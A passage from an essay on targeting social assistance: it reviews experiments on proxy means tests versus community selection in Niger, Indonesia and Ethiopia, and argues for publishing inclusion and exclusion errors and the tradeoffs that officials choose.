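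The proxy means test selected poorer households than the other two methods did, with consumption 10–13% lower and a poverty rate five to eight percentage points higher. People who had received nothing were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to want a formula used again than to want community selection used again. Almost half of the respondents thought that committee members tried to benefit themselves, and Premand and Schnitzer found that some members did try to manipulate the rankings. The programme also reduced poverty by 9% more among households selected by the proxy means test than among those chosen by the community.

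Payment size does not explain the contrast with Indonesia, because the Indonesian payments, at almost $1,000, were larger. The process may explain part of it. Indonesian residents ranked their neighbours together in one meeting, while in Niger small committees made the rankings and staff combined them afterwards. Participation does not seem essential, though, since Indonesians were just as satisfied when only leaders attended. Trust in local leaders may also differ between the two countries. The survey's timing may matter too, because Premand and Schnitzer surveyed people a few months after regular payments had begun, when those left out could see what others were receiving. A government therefore cannot assume that either method will be more acceptable, and a trial in a few districts would cost little compared with a national programme that people reject.

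### Discretion and favouritism in Ethiopia

In Indonesia and Niger, officials decided how many households to pay. Abay, Berhane and colleagues (2024), in *Targeting Social Assistance in Fragile Settings*, let local leaders decide this too. In 180 Ethiopian communities, a committee of six, typically including an official, an elder, a religious leader and representatives of women and young people, ranked 20 households by need and divided either 10,000 birr (about $180) or 20,000 birr among them. Most committees had to rank households by five criteria, such as lack of food or land, but one group set its own. A comparison group made the same decisions with imaginary money.

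Halving the budget cut the number of recipients by about 10% and the average payment by 43%. The leaders preferred paying each household less to refusing many of them. A planner with a strong aversion to inequality might do the same, but Abay and colleagues suspect that the leaders also feared how the households they refused would react.

The next table compares the committees that had real money. Abay and colleagues measured poverty with consumption surveys from 2019 and from 2023, after the payments. The inclusion errors are shares of recipients, based on the 2019 survey.

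| Committee | Households paid | Exclusion error, 2019 data | Exclusion error, 2023 data | Exclusion error of a lottery | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, 10,000 birr | 72% | 25% | 22% | 28% | 63% |
| Fixed criteria, 20,000 birr | 80% | 20% | 11% | 20% | 71% |
| Own criteria, 20,000 birr | 85% | 7% | 6% | 15% | 70% |

*Who gets what?* (2026), the researchers' summary for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), concludes that discretion improved targeting. Measured against the 2019 data, committees with fixed criteria and the larger budget did no better than a lottery, while those that set their own criteria missed far fewer poor households. But the 2019 data were four years old when the committees met. Measured against the 2023 data, the gap is only five percentage points and could be due to chance. Discretion probably helped, but the size of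 the benefit is uncertain. It also led leaders to favour households close to recent fighting.

Favouritism was greatest where leaders had real money, a larger budget and fixed criteria. In those communities, a household whose ties to the leaders were one standard deviation closer than average was four to five percentage points more likely to be paid. The fixed criteria did not prevent this, and nobody checked whether the leaders followed them. Abay and colleagues suggest that unverified rules can even help conceal favouritism.

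The committees could also keep up to 10% of the money for "administrative costs". Among those with 20,000 birr and fixed criteria, 93% took the maximum, compared with 81% of those with 10,000 birr and 45% of those dividing imaginary money. *Incentives, Administrative Capture and Preference Aggregation in Community-Based Targeting* (Abay, Berhane and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, adds that committees kept more than their members had proposed individually. The organisers had allowed this and the work took time, so it was not theft, but it shows that a group decision is not automatically more public-spirited than a private one.

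Tight budgets already force communities to make such choices in Ethiopia's main safety net, which is supposed to pay every member of an eligible household in full. *What is the optimal locus of control for social assistance programs?* infers local priorities from how communities divide the money when it falls short. Communities give more to teenage girls than to teenage boys, and more to elderly people than to working-age adults.

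The evidence from the three countries supports giving residents a large role in deciding which kinds of hardship count and in finding families the formula misses. It offers weaker support for letting them handle the money without an outside check. A village also cannot decide the size of the national budget.

### Putting the choice on the record

Whoever sets the tradeoff, other people can judge the choice only if they can see it. The first step is to publish inclusion and exclusion errors at several levels of coverage, as Hanna and Olken did in their simulations for Indonesia and Peru. These figures usually leave out people without a score, so an agency should also publish an estimate of how many poor households are missing from its registry.

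The next step is to state the exchange ratio (how much worse it is to miss a poor household than to pay a non-poor one) and who approved it. For the invented district, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and target group | Raise the consumption of the 300 poor households, measured per person |
| Decision | 450 places at $0.50 a day, costing $225 a day |
| Expected errors | Exclusion 22%, inclusion 48% |
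| Alternatives rejected | 300 places (40% and 40%); 1,000 places (0% and 70%) |
| Exchange ratio | Between 1.7 and 7.5 |
| Model choices | Label, loss function, treatment of households without scores |
| Approved by | A named minister, after a vote in parliament |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if the budget changes |

If the budget covers only 150 places, the minister would have to sign a ratio that may be below one. The minister could reasonably answer that they had asked for more money, and the record should then include the request and the refusal.

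Governments have published such value judgements before. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, recommends a ρ of 1.3 for weighing gains to richer and poorer people. This makes a pound worth about two and a half times as much to someone with half the income. Officials took the number from research on how income affects wellbeing, so the public can see it but did not choose it. Publishing a ratio can also mean little if officials calculate it to fit a budget they already have.

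A written record of objectives has some legal backing in Europe. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and developers will have to document what these systems are designed to optimise. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). However, the documents are for regulators, so applicants may never see them.

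People without statistical training can discuss the tradeoff if they have concrete cases. Organisers could ask a group of residents which they would pay, a widow living on $2.10 a day in her son's house or a family of six living on $1.90 a day each. They could then ask whether to add 150 places to the district's programme if about 55 would go to poor households and 95 to others. The Indonesian meetings opened with a simple version of this, a 15-minute discussion of what distinguishes poor households from richer ones. In Ethiopia, committees that could set their own criteria added household size and the lack of an able-bodied member.

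In the Ethiopian experiment, members with extreme views had a disproportionate influence on the committee's decision when the money was real, but the most popular view prevailed when it was imaginary. Organisers should therefore record each person's answers privately before the discussion starts. They should also treat answers about imaginary budgets with caution, including the Mexican residents' choices between hypothetical households.

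The last safeguard is to let excluded people challenge the result. In the Indonesian experiment, staff posted the list of recipients in places such as mosques and food stalls, with a box of cards asking whether any poor households were missing and whether any listed households were not poor. This is a cheap way to look for both errors, but staff collected the cards after the money had gone out, and posting the list publicly reveals who is poor. In Niger, staff read the list aloud at an assembly where villagers could object to a household's inclusion, though very few did. Such objections can only correct inclusion errors, so the organisers should also ask who is missing.

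A right to challenge is also of little use to people who do not think they were entitled to anything. Colombia's pandemic payments arrived without an application, and López told CHRGJ's audience that recipients felt as if they had won a lottery. People who see a payment as a prize have no reason to appeal when they do not get it. An agency that wants to hear about its exclusion errors has to tell every household it excludes that the programme was meant for people in poverty, why it decided the household did not qualify, and where to object.
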